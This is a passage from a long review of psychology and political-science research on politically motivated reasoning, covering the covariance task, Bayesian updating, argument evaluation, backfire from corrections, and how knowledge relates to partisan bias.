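| Insincere answers | Understands the table and reports the opposite | Grows, because only people who found the answer can withhold it | Paying for correct answers |

In the best data, prior belief accounts for a small part of the gap. The larger part is associated with party affiliation, but the experiments can't yet show whether group loyalty causes it.

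### Doubting a surprising study

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, sometimes requires a person to distrust a study because its result is surprising, even though this can look like bias.

Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that banning concealed handguns cuts crime. She also thinks that half of all studies are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half are unsound and reach it only 50% of the time. She then reads a study that found a ban raised crime.

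A sound study would produce that result 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of the time, by her lights. An unsound one would produce it 50% of the time. Since she thought the two kinds equally common, the probability that this study is sound is

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%

If the same study had found that the ban cut crime, the 26% would become 74%, and she would think the study 60% likely to be sound. Her opinion of the same methods depends on the result, even if she doesn't care what other people on her side think.

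The unwelcome study still lowers her confidence that bans cut crime, from 80% to 63%. A second reader starts at 20%, thinks the study is probably sound, and drops to 10%. The two disagree about the quality of the research, but both become less confident, and their views end up slightly closer together.

This example doesn't fit the covariance task perfectly, because participants in that task only have to report what the table shows. Their views on guns don't affect whether 74.8% is less than 83.6%, but those views are relevant to the answer of someone who is unsure of her arithmetic. Our first reader expects about 62% of studies to find that bans cut crime. If her calculation gives the opposite result and she thinks her calculations are right 60% of the time, she should conclude that she probably made a mistake. If she thinks they are right 90% of the time, she should trust the calculation.

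Sensible use of prior beliefs can produce a congeniality gap in reading tables, and the gap should narrow as people get better with numbers. When people judge a study's credibility, however, the more able may know more about the subject and hold firmer views on it, which would make a surprising study look worse to them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, point out that bias could then seem to grow with numeracy even though nobody reasoned towards a conclusion they wanted.

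### Party or belief?

Experimenters can randomly assign the table a participant sees but not the participant's party, so party loyalty and prior belief remain confounded, as they were in the original experiment. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common designs of this kind often can't show that a political motive caused the bias.

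Kahan accepts that people's judgements of evidence correlate with their prior beliefs, but he thinks the correlation is misleading because a third variable, the wish to hold beliefs that suit one's identity, causes both. That may be true, and it would fit the same data.

One remedy is to measure beliefs beforehand and compare people who share them. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in the three studies in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Political identity still affected reasoning after they controlled for prior factual beliefs, but about equally for sophisticated and unsophisticated people. They found fairly consistent evidence that sophistication strengthened the effect of prior beliefs.

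That second finding needn't mean that clever people are more biased. Someone who follows Bayes' rule lets prior beliefs affect her view of a study, and people who reason less consistently may do so less. In another experiment, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020, *Bayesian or biased?*) compared people's changes of mind with a Bayesian benchmark and found no sign that analytic thinkers were more biased in processing political information.

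Stagnaro and colleagues also separated the effect of prior beliefs from that of political congeniality, using the covariance task. The gap between congenial and uncongenial results was 9.3 points before they controlled for prior beliefs and 8.1 points afterwards. Separately, people were about 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched what they already thought (p = 0.014).

Controlling for belief reduced the party gap by 1.2 points, and the effect of belief was 6.1 points, so the overlap between party and belief was 1.2/6.1, or about 0.2. If the researchers coded both as yes or no, a result that suited people's politics was only about 20 percentage points more likely to match their beliefs than one that didn't. That is surprisingly little for issues chosen because they divide the parties. Yu and Opfer found a similarly weak link on gun control, a correlation of 0.24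 between politics and the belief that gun control increases crime.

The remaining 8 points could overstate or understate the effect of group loyalty, however. If the survey questions captured people's beliefs only roughly, the figure for party still includes some of the effect of belief and is too high. If group loyalty shaped those beliefs in the first place, as Kahan thinks, controlling for them removes part of the effect he wants to measure, and the figure is too low.

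Kahan's explanation also relies on mistaken beliefs doing little harm to the person who holds them. That assumption fits climate change and gun laws better than it fits vaccines. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre remark that during the pandemic, many people in groups where vaccine scepticism had become a sign of membership risked their lives rather than give it up. Either protecting an identity isn't always in a person's interest, or these people sincerely thought the vaccine was the greater risk.

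### A conflicting result on party and numeracy

*Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Guay and Johnston, 2021) reports the best available evidence against the claim that numeracy makes no difference. Guay and Johnston ran two national survey experiments, mainly to find out whether conservatives are more biased than liberals. Participants in the first read tables with the familiar four numbers, on issues that included abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. Guay and Johnston defined congeniality in three ways for the same participants, by whether the correct answer suited their position on the issue, their ideology or their party.

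Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reran the analysis and found no coding errors. They also tested whether numeracy changed the size of the bias. The next table converts their log-odds figures to percentage points, for accuracy near 50%.

| Congenial to the participant's | Participants | Congeniality gap | Growth per standard deviation of numeracy |
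|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the issue | 1,435 | 15 points | 1 point (p = 0.69) |
| Ideology | 956 | 15 points | 8 points (p = 0.03) |
| Party | 1,198 | 12 points | 9 points (p = 0.008) |

The gap is about as large however congeniality is defined, but it grows with numeracy only when congeniality means agreement with a person's ideology or party. Kahan's theory predicts this pattern, because it holds that the threat comes from disagreeing with one's group. When congeniality means agreement with a person's party, the growth is also close to the original estimate of about 10 points.

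The result has some weaknesses. The three estimates come from overlapping groups of people, and Briggs and colleagues ran the test to check whether differences in mathematical ability distorted their main findings, not to test motivated numeracy. The margin of error for party is about ±7 points. Stagnaro and colleagues, who count this experiment among those with mixed results, estimated the growth at 0.2 points, with a margin of about ±4. The average of the two estimates, weighted towards the more precise one, is about 3 points (±4). Even under the definition most favourable to the hypothesis, then, the effect is small and may not exist.

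The pattern is also the opposite of what Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found in their three studies, where sophistication strengthened the effect of belief but did not change the effect of identity. Position on an issue isn't the same as a factual belief, since someone can favour a gun ban on principle while doubting that it cuts crime. But the two projects' results for identity itself conflict, so neither can settle the question.

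Guay and Johnston did rule out one other motive, the need for certainty. Psychologists have long argued that conservatives have a greater need for certainty, which might make unwelcome evidence harder for them to accept. Conservatives in these surveys did report a greater need, but people who reported a greater need weren't noticeably more biased, and bias differed little between left and right.

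### Belief in place of party

Yu and Opfer found no motivated numeracy effect when they used political outlook. In an unplanned analysis, they instead used the attitude toward gun control or the skin cream that each participant had stated beforehand. They scored how strongly that attitude agreed with the data the participant later saw, and tested whether the effect of this agreement on accuracy depended on numeracy.

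Each additional standard deviation of numeracy multiplied the effect of agreement on the odds of a correct answer by 1.69 for gun control (95% interval 1.29 to 2.26) and by 2.10 for the cream (1.46 to 3.12). The effect of agreement grew with numeracy whether participants read tables or number lines.

The result for the cream is hard to explain as identity protection, since people's beliefs about a fictional skin cream don't affect their friendships. Yu and Opfer found that participants already had leanings about the cream, with 57% inclined to think it would increase rashes and 38% inclined the other way. They conclude that prior belief drives motivated numeracy, which they suggest may reflect a general overconfidence among people who are good with numbers.

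But an odds ratio above 1 shows only that the gap moved in the congenial direction as numeracy rose, not that there was a congenial gap to begin with. The next table gives the accuracy that their regressions imply for people who read a table, assuming they measured numeracy and attitude in standard deviations. Low and high numeracy are one standard deviation below and above average. Data that contradict and match a person's beliefs are defined the same way, using attitude.

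| Topic | Numeracy | Data match beliefs | Data contradict beliefs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Low | 36% | 63% | −27 points |
| Gun control | High | 50% | 28% | +22 points |
| Skin cream | Low | 6% | 67% | −61 points |
| Skin cream | High | 43% | 53% | −10 points |

Only numerate participants who read about guns favoured the answer they believed. The less numerate favoured the answer they didn't believe, by a very large margin when the data were about skin cream. Even highly numerate people did slightly better when the skin cream data contradicted their beliefs. Across both formats, accuracy on gun control was nearly equal for data that matched people's attitudes (50%) and data that didn't (52%).

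No theory of bias predicts that people will favor answers that contradict their own beliefs. Careless clicking, which may explain the other oddities in these data, could also explain this. Someone who drags the rating bar towards "increase" and later clicks the first answer, "decrease", will be right whenever the data contradict the stated belief and wrong whenever they match it. A modest number of such people could produce the large negative gaps in the table and, with them, much of the interaction, though this too is a guess.

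Stagnaro and colleagues tested the same idea on a better sample and found little support for it. The effect of matching prior beliefs grew by 0.7 points per standard deviation of numeracy (p = 0.80). The margin of error is about ±5 points, so modest growth remains possible. Still, numeracy predicted accuracy in their sample, as expected, and their result is preferable.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

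McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, examined how people arrive at answers that suit their politics. Across three studies, 2,799 participants interpreted data on gun control. In the first two, people again reached the right conclusion more often when it favored their side. Neither numeracy nor cognitive effort was related to the size of this gap, though both made people more accurate in general.

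McKenna and Dunning then examined people's reasons. People who liked the correct conclusion reached it more often, but they were no better at finding a valid statistical argument for it. Their extra correct answers came with reasons that didn't support the conclusion.

The original gun table shows how this could happen without any skill with proportions. In the version where the ban works, a supporter of gun control can look only at the cities where crime fell, 75 with a ban and 21 without, and reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. An opponent can look only at the cities where crime rose, 223 with a ban and 107 without, and reach the opposite conclusion just as easily.

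This could explain why numeracy and the gap appear unrelated. Suppose a fifth of readers calculate properly and have no bias, while the others pick a convenient comparison and have a gap of 12 points. The overall gap is then 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points. If 30% of readers one standard deviation higher in numeracy calculate properly, their gap is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points. Numeracy narrows the gap by 1.2 points in this example, which is too little for even the largest replication to detect.

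The second study showed that the pattern was not due to forced guessing, where people who have no idea must pick one of two answers and go with the one they like. The third dealt with insincere answers. People's reasons, good or bad, had some influence across several scenarios, which suggests that participants weren't simply stating their side's conclusion regardless of the data. McKenna and Dunning call the process "expressive rationalization", meaning that people find a convenient reason, valid or not, for the conclusion they prefer.

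Insincerity probably still plays some part, since paying people for correct answers has reduced the gap in other experiments. Also, when people are asked for their reasons, someone who picked an answer first and then invented a reason will look much like someone whom the bad reason persuaded. The third study helps tell them apart, because a reason made up on the spot shouldn't affect how someone answers later problems.

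Statistical training did not reduce the gap, which is unsurprising if people stop at the first comparison that gives them the answer they want, even when they know the right method. Printing the percentages in the table, which Gustafsson and colleagues tried, may work better because it shows readers the valid comparison.

### Motivation to reason

McKenna and Dunning's results also bear on the mechanism that Kahan and colleagues proposed for their original finding. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reconstructed this mechanism and argue that even if the motivated numeracy effect were real and worked as Kahan and colleagues describe, it would not be evidence of motivated reasoning.

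Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as unconsciously giving evidence more or less weight than it deserves, depending on whether it suits one's group. The popular picture of a clever partisan who is good at finding fault with unwelcome evidence fits this definition well.

The mechanism behind the gun experiment is different. Readers who dislike their first impression of the table look again, and the numerate ones find their mistake, while readers who like their first impression stop there.

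People who re-examine the data don't give the evidence the wrong weight. Numerate partisans do the calculation the task requires, in the same way as they do for the skin cream. The threat gives numerate and less numerate people the same reason to think, but less numerate people more often get the calculation wrong. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that the mechanism involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning".

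The other half of the mechanism, in which readers stop at a welcome first impression, is incomplete. Numerate people often calculate when the topic is a skin cream, which doesn't threaten them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they stop calculating when the topic is guns. The philosopher Neil Levy suggested that able people hold back their reasoning because they see that the correct answer will threaten their identity. But the table is designed to hide the threat, so readers could recognize it only by doing the calculation that Levy thinks they avoid.

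Perhaps numerate partisans fear bad news whenever the subject is political, and so don't look closely at a table that seems to support their side. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre think this is more like avoiding a newspaper than misjudging its contents. The fear is a motive not to reason, and less numerate people can have it too.

Their argument requires only that this mechanism could be the true one, because then a gap that grows with numeracy could arise without anyone giving evidence the wrong weight. They don't claim that the effect would support the rival science comprehension thesis, which predicts that the gap shrinks as numeracy rises.

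How much this matters depends on how motivated reasoning is defined. In Kunda's account, bias enters when people search for reasons, so checking only the results you dislike counts as motivated reasoning. Some epistemologists would add that a person who could easily have obtained a piece of evidence, and should have, is irrational to keep a belief without it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre discuss this view and leave it open. Their criticism therefore weakens Kahan's claim that the effect is special evidence for identity protection, but it doesn't show that partisan readers reason well.

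The mechanism also conflicts with some evidence. If it were right, people would get congenial answers right because they calculate, but McKenna and Dunning found that liking the conclusion didn't lead people to valid reasons. The mechanism depends on a misleading first impression, but Baker and colleagues found a gap in tables where the quick comparison was correct.

### The bias beyond the table

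The covariance task is one of many ways to measure partisan bias. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people evaluate the same information more favourably when it supports rather than challenges their politics. The average bias, expressed as a correlation, was 0.245, and it was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

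A correlation of 0.245 is equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between ratings of congenial and uncongenial information. On a question that half of people get right, that would be a gap of about 25 percentage points. The gap in the original gun experiment was therefore typical, and the 9-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found was much smaller than average. One reason may be that the covariance task has a correct answer, which leaves people less room to favour their side than they have when rating how convincing something is. Published studies with small samples also tend to exaggerate effects.

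Guay and Johnston's second experiment asked people to judge a study's quality. When people liked the result, they were more inclined to accept that the sample was large enough, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and to accept a causal claim, by about 0.3 to 0.4. These biases are smaller than the average in the meta-analysis, but they appeared whether the researchers defined people's side by party, ideology or position on the issue.

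Something similar happens with verbal arguments. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluations of arguments more than argument quality did.

The psychologists Baron and Jost objected that the experiments in the meta-analysis don't measure bias, and that participants were updating their beliefs rationally, as in the example of the surprising study. The team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto 2019) that they had picked the studies least open to this objection, and that laypeople also regard the behaviour as biased. The second reply is weak, because laypeople would probably also call the reader in the Bayesian example biased when she rates the same methods 60% or 34% likely to be sound depending on the result.

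The first reply is stronger but not conclusive. Ditto and colleagues acknowledged that research on motivated reasoning faces a catch-22. To arouse a political motive, researchers need a subject that people care about, and people already have beliefs about those subjects.

One way to separate identity from prior belief is to change the motive and leave the beliefs alone. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim used two survey experiments to test when partisans dismiss uncongenial information. Congenial and uncongenial information both persuaded them when no cues stirred up their feelings, but evidence changed fewer minds when the context was hostile. The identity explanation predicts this result, but prior belief alone does not. A reader who relied only on her prior beliefs would respond to the same evidence in the same way in both settings, unless the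 hostility also made her trust the source less.

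## Do politically knowledgeable people resist opposing arguments more?

Seven years before Kahan and colleagues collected their gun-control data, two political scientists reported that the best-informed people were the most biased. They studied how people judge arguments rather than how they read tables. Most political arguments, unlike tables, have no correct reading, so researchers can't mark a supporter of gun control wrong for calling the other side's case weak. They look instead for uneven treatment, such as whether people look for flaws in the arguments they dislike and accept the others without much thought.

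Many experiments have found that people are more critical of arguments that oppose their views. The evidence that political knowledge strengthens this bias is older and more limited. Large tests have found little support for the further claim that opposing evidence makes knowledgeable people hold their original views more strongly.

### The Stony Brook experiments

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) reported two experiments with students at Stony Brook University in New York, 126 in the first and 136 in the second. Each student did one task on gun control and one on affirmative action.

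One task measured which arguments people look for. A computer screen held sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled only with the organisation behind it. For gun control, the sources were the Democratic and Republican parties, the National Rifle Association and a group that campaigned against handguns. The researchers told students to be even-handed and let them open eight arguments, then counted how many came from sources on the student's own side.

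The other task measured how people treat arguments they haven't chosen. The researchers told students to set aside their feelings about the issue and rate the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. A computer timed how long students spent on each argument. Students also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments, and the researchers sorted these into thoughts that supported the argument and thoughts that attacked it.

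Students answered questions about their attitude to the issue before and after each task, so the researchers could check whether attitudes had become more extreme. The researchers also measured political knowledge with a 17-question test and compared the highest-scoring third of students, whom they called sophisticated, with the lowest-scoring third. They separately compared students with the strongest and weakest attitudes.

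Students rated the arguments on their own side as stronger, despite the instructions. They spent longer on opposing arguments and used the time to attack them, while mostly accepting those they agreed with, a pattern called disconfirmation bias. When they could choose what to read, they opened more arguments from like-minded sources, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Their attitudes were stronger after reading than before, which the researchers called attitude polarization. These patterns were clearest among the students with the most knowledge and those with the strongest attitudes.

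The thoughts that students listed are better evidence than the reading times. Someone may read an opposing argument slowly just because it is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity doesn't explain a list of objections as easily. Objecting isn't always a bias, though. A student who has followed the gun debate for years has probably already heard the replies to the other side's usual points, and may rate those points as weak because she thinks the replies are correct. The task can't distinguish this from wanting the other side's arguments to fail, since nobody knows how strong the arguments really are.

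The comparison by knowledge is the weakest part of the design. The two studies had 126 and 136 students, so the most and least knowledgeable thirds had about 42 to 45 students each. Each student rated arguments on only one issue, so a comparison within one issue in one study had a little over 20 students per group. With groups that small, their bias has to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations for the comparison to have 80% power. With both issues combined, the figure is about 0.6. Those are large differences by the usual standards of psychology, so any significant result here probably overstates the true difference. The researchers did see the pattern across two studies, two issues and several measures, which makes pure chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't establish how big the difference is.

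The students were also all taking university courses in politics, which narrows the range of knowledge. The "unsophisticated" ones were students who did badly on a test compared with their classmates, not citizens who ignore the news.

Another problem with the polarization finding is that no group answered the attitude questions twice without reading arguments in between. Answering questions about an issue and then thinking about it for several minutes might strengthen an opinion, whatever the arguments said. However, random error in a questionnaire tends to move extreme scores back towards the middle the second time, so it would have hidden polarization rather than created it.

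### The follow-up and the missing replication

In *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009) set out to replicate and extend the earlier findings on eight issues, some local and some national. They concentrated on the disconfirmation bias and varied the format of the arguments.

The bias appeared again, attitudes again became more extreme, and people seemed unable to put their prior beliefs aside. As before, the size of the bias was related to both political knowledge and the strength of a person's prior attitude. The format of the argument made no difference, which suggests that the original result didn't depend on how the arguments were worded or laid out.

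The follow-up tested eight issues, which answers the worry that gun control and affirmative action, the issues in the first study, might be unusual. But it was not independent, because Taber led both studies. It also did not test whether people choose sources that share their views, so it neither supports nor weakens that finding.

Unlike the gun-control experiment, the 2006 experiments do not appear to have been directly replicated by an independent team. *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), described a plan to replicate a 2023 study by Bago and colleagues, which the speakers read as showing that elaborate reasoning strengthens motivated reasoning. They planned to reduce possible biases in the sample, choose its size with a power analysis, and then manipulate people's motives directly. Their replication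 would test a related idea with a different task, and it would not show whether politically knowledgeable people are harder on opposing arguments.

There is much less doubt that people rate arguments for their own side as stronger. The meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues and Hedrih's experiments on verbal arguments both support this. But nobody outside the original group has used the same procedure to check the role of knowledge.

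### Calling an argument weak and moving away from it

A person can think an argument is poor and still be slightly persuaded by it. The reader of the surprising gun study doubted the research, but it still lowered her confidence in the ban. She resisted the evidence only in the sense that it changed her view less than a study she trusted would have.

Suppose a student rates her support for gun control at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. She reads four arguments in favour, each raising her support by 2 points, and four against. Her final rating depends on how she treats the four opposing arguments.

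| Treatment of opposing arguments | Effect of each one | Support after the four opposing arguments alone | Support after all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives them full weight | −2 | 62 | 70 |
| Gives them half weight | −1 | 66 | 74 |
| Ignores them | 0 | 70 | 78 |
| Moves away from them | +1 | 74 | 82 |

Her support rises above 70 in each of the last three rows, but only the last row shows backfire, also called backlash, in which an argument strengthens the opinion it attacks. A person who reads a balanced set of arguments and discounts the opposing ones ends up more extreme, even if every argument moved her toward the side it supported. So the polarization Taber and Lodge reported does not require backfire, and an experiment that finds no backfire doesn't necessarily refute them.

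If opposing arguments backfire, people who see only those arguments should move further from the position being argued for. If people discount opposing arguments, they should still move towards that position, but by less than they would move in response to equally strong arguments for their own side. Discounting is harder to test, because researchers have to know that the two sets of arguments are equally strong.

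Discounting an opposing argument can also be reasonable, and *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tries to identify the cases where it isn't. Its design relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Each piece of information multiplies the odds that a claim is true by some factor, so the order in which the information arrives doesn't change the result. Someone who starts at even odds, hears an argument that triples them, and then learns of a disliked politician's endorsement that halves them ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A Bayesian who learns of the endorsement first also ends at 60%. But if the endorsement makes her want to reject the claim, she may let the argument that follows multiply the odds by only 1.5 instead of 3. She then ends at 0.75 to 1, or 43%.

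In their first study, Little and Nunnari randomly varied which party's real endorsement of a ballot proposition participants saw, and when they saw it. If the timing affected participants' judgments, that would suggest the endorsement changed their motive for processing the information that followed. A researcher could measure political knowledge in the same design and test whether the timing matters more for people who know more. That would be a cleaner test than comparing how harshly two groups grade an argument, because it doesn't depend on how good the argument is.

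### A correction that backfired among the knowledgeable

The backfire claim became famous through research on correcting false beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) ran four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. The corrections often failed to reduce the false belief among people inclined to hold it, and in several cases they increased it. In the best-known case, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

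A later experiment linked backfire to political knowledge. Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013), in *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, studied the claim by Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, that President Obama's health plan would create a "death panel" to decide who deserved care. In March 2011 they recruited 948 Americans from an opt-in online panel. Everyone read a short news article about Palin's claim. A randomly chosen group saw a version that ended with a paragraph saying that non-partisan experts had found the claim wrong and that the bill would only have paid for voluntary end-of-life counselling.

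Participants had already rated how warmly they felt towards Palin, from 0 to 100. They also answered five questions about politics, such as the length of a senator's term and the name of the British prime minister. They had 30 seconds for each, which left little time to look up the answers. Afterwards they said how far they agreed that the plan would have created panels with the power to deny care to elderly patients, and whether they approved of the health care law.

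The correction worked for people with little political knowledge (one right answer out of five) who felt neutral or warm towards Palin, and for people with a lot of knowledge (four right answers) who felt cold towards her. But among knowledgeable people, it increased belief in death panels in those who rated her at 79 or above, and also increased strong disapproval of the law in those who rated her at 89 or above. The combined effect of the correction, feelings towards Palin and knowledge was statistically significant for both outcomes.

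A theory of skilled resistance predicts this result, but the result concerns only a small part of the sample. Only about 19% of participants, roughly 180 people, got four or five answers right. Palin's average rating was 35, and even Republicans gave her an average of only 54. If a fifth of the knowledgeable participants rated her at 79 or above, which is probably generous, that would be 36 people, about 18 in each condition.

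The estimate for that corner depends heavily on everybody else. In the statistical model, the effect of the correction on belief is

effect = a + b·P + c·K + d·P·K

where P is the rating of Palin and K is the knowledge score. These four numbers have to fit all 948 people. The correction may have helped less knowledgeable Palin supporters a lot, and knowledgeable opponents a little, without harming anyone. A model of this shape can nevertheless predict harm at the far end of both scales, because the terms can only change at a steady rate. Nyhan and colleagues report that adding the interactions significantly improved the model's fit. That supports the idea that the effect varied, but it doesn't show that the effect really changed direction.

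A correction could also help knowledgeable people less because they have already heard it. Palin made her claim in August 2009, and a poll found a week later that 86% of Americans had heard it. By March 2011, people who follow politics had probably met the rebuttal many times. Those who still believed in death panels had not been convinced by it, so reading it again was unlikely to help. People who paid less attention may have been reading it for the first time. This would explain why a correction does less for knowledgeable supporters, but not why it would do harm. It also doesn't easily explain why the correction helped knowledgeable people who disliked Palin, since they had presumably heard the rebuttal too.

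### Larger tests of backfire

Other researchers then tested corrections on 52 politically divisive issues, where backfire should be easiest to find. Across five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they found no correction that backfired. People mostly accepted the facts, even when those facts reflected badly on their own side. The number of issues matters as much as the number of people, because any single issue could be an exception.

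Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested responses to policy information and arguments, rather than corrections, in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. Two of the experiments used Mechanical Turk and one used a nationally representative sample. They found no evidence of backlash, even under conditions that should favour it according to theories of backlash.

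The minimum-wage experiment had 1,169 participants, whom the researchers divided by their attitude before they saw any information. The published article printed the wrong table for this outcome, so the estimates below come from *Errata*, a note that lists eight corrections to the article, none of which changes a conclusion. A positive estimate means more support for raising the minimum wage, and the estimates adjust for characteristics such as age, education and party.

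| Attitude beforehand | People | Effect of information in favour | Effect of information against | Difference between seeing only one and only the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed a rise | 343 | +0.77 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 356 | +0.55 | −0.66 | 1.21 |
| Supported a rise | 470 | +0.35 | −0.48 | 0.83 |

Opponents became less opposed after seeing the case for a rise, and supporters became less keen after seeing the case against it, both by margins well beyond chance. Uncongenial information therefore didn't backfire in either group. Which case people saw shifted opponents and supporters by about the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changed.

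These figures also bear on the weaker claim that people discount uncongenial evidence, which predicts that they move less on information they dislike. Supporters instead moved more on the information they disliked (0.48) than on the information they liked (0.35). The difference looks even larger for opponents, but that result is less secure than it looks, because opponents who saw an unrelated placebo also scored 0.34 higher than the model's baseline. Measured against that placebo group, information in favour and information against each moved opponents by between 0.4 and 0.5 points.

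A ceiling effect could explain part of the pattern, because supporters were already close to the top of the scale and congenial information could barely move them higher. People have also usually heard their own side's case before. Neither point supports the backfire hypothesis, because people at the extreme of a scale had plenty of room to move towards uncongenial information, and they did.

The capital punishment experiment gave 686 people two studies each, either both in favour of the death penalty, both against it, or one of each. Supporters shifted 0.33 points against it for each unit of opposing information. Opponents shifted 0.07 points towards it for each unit of favourable information, which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between seeing two favourable studies and seeing two opposing ones was 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. So opponents were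 somewhat resistant to persuasion, but favourable information did not make them more opposed to the death penalty.

Guess and Coppock also used a machine-learning method to estimate a separate effect for each participant. They reported that the estimated effect of positive information was positive for 93% of them. That figure came from one run of a random procedure, and *Errata* reports 97.7% to 99.6% across ten new runs with a current version of the software. Each person's estimate relies partly on data from people with similar measured traits, so the method could miss a small group that reacts badly for reasons the study didn't measure. But the estimates make it unlikely that backlash is common among strong partisans or people with extreme views.

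Twenty survey experiments from the same research programme, on convenience and national samples, also found that people shift their views slightly towards the information they see, regardless of their background, initial beliefs or ideology. In most cases the change lasted at least ten days. On this account, opposing groups move in the same direction and the gap between them stays roughly the same.

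That conflicts with the polarization in the Stony Brook experiments, possibly because the methods differ. The persuasion experiments compare randomly assigned groups, so any effect of answering the questions occurs in every group and cancels out. Taber and Lodge compared the same students before and after, so their results could include that effect. Their students also spent much of the session rating arguments and writing down objections, which may have hardened their opinions. If so, people would polarize when they argue back but not when they simply receive information. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

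Nyhan and Reifler have moved away from the general claim. They later worked with two of its critics on experiments in which fact-checks of Donald Trump made even his supporters' beliefs more accurate, although the fact-checks barely changed how people felt about him. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that corrections usually do some good, and that others had exaggerated how general the backfire finding was. He argued that false beliefs persist because the benefit of a correction fades and because politicians and the media keep repeating false claims. Both can happen even if people aren't skilled at resisting evidence.

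### Knowledge or strength of attitude?

The large experiments are strong evidence against backfire, but they provide less evidence about the role of political knowledge. The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* examines whether the effects varied with how extreme people's attitudes were, how important they found the issue, how consistent their views were, and their party and ideology, but not with their political knowledge. The article's results are therefore compatible with knowledgeable people discounting opposing arguments more than others do.

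The studies that did measure knowledge cannot easily separate its effect from that of attitude strength. People who care about politics tend to learn about it, so knowledgeable groups usually contain more people with strong views. Suppose that only attitude strength affects bias, and that people rate their own side's arguments 20 points higher than the other side's if their attitudes are strong and 5 points higher if they are weak. If 70% of a knowledgeable group and 30% of a less knowledgeable group have strong attitudes, the average bias is 15.5 points in the knowledgeable group and 9.5 in the other. The knowledgeable group would be 6 points more biased even though knowledge itself had no effect.

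Taber and Lodge compared students by knowledge and by strength separately, which can't rule this out. Taber, Cann and Kucsova also report that both variables moderated the bias, but we would expect that result whether each had its own effect or one was mostly a proxy for the other.

The theory itself makes a more specific prediction. Knowledge supplies the objections and a strong attitude supplies the reason to use them, so a person who knows a lot but doesn't care should be fairly even-handed. A researcher who gives each person a bias score, meaning the average rating of congenial arguments minus the average rating of opposing ones, could fit

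bias = a + b·S + c·K + d·S·K

where S is strength of attitude and K is knowledge. If knowledge only stands in for strength, c and d are both zero. If it is a tool that people use in defence of strong opinions, d is above zero.

This takes a much larger sample than any of the Stony Brook studies had. With everything measured in standard deviations, the number of people needed to detect c with 80% power is about

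N = (2.8/c)² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between knowledge and strength. If c is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, that comes to about 1,050 people, compared with 262 in the two 2006 studies together. Detecting d would take a sample of similar size if the effect were equally large, and the people who know a lot and care little, who are especially useful for telling the two apart, are rare.

The death-panel experiment comes closest to this test, because it let the effect of knowledge depend on how people felt about Palin. Its three-way interaction is probably the best single piece of evidence that knowledge changes how people respond to unwelcome information. But liking a politician isn't the same as having a strong attitude to health care, and the experiment included few knowledgeable people who liked Palin. No published replication has tested knowledge in the same way, and studies of dozens of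 other issues have not found the backfire that made the experiment striking.

In the three studies by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, sophistication strengthened the effect of prior beliefs but not of political identity. These results fit a modest version of the older claim. People who know more may rely more on what they already believe, but there is little evidence that they do so to defend their party.

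## Are knowledgeable partisans further apart in surveys?

In opinion surveys, which record what people already believe, the most able people on each political side are the furthest apart on climate change and a few other subjects. But many subjects don't show this pattern, and it would appear even if ability had no effect on how fairly people reason.

### Climate change and nuclear power

The best-known survey appears in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012). In January 2010, a representative sample of 1,540 Americans rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions about basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and fourteen numeracy problems. The researchers combined these answers into one ability score.

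They divided people mainly by worldview rather than party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike government interference, and they rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians" hold the opposite views and rated it at 7.4. The gap widened with ability, because concern rose slightly with ability among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

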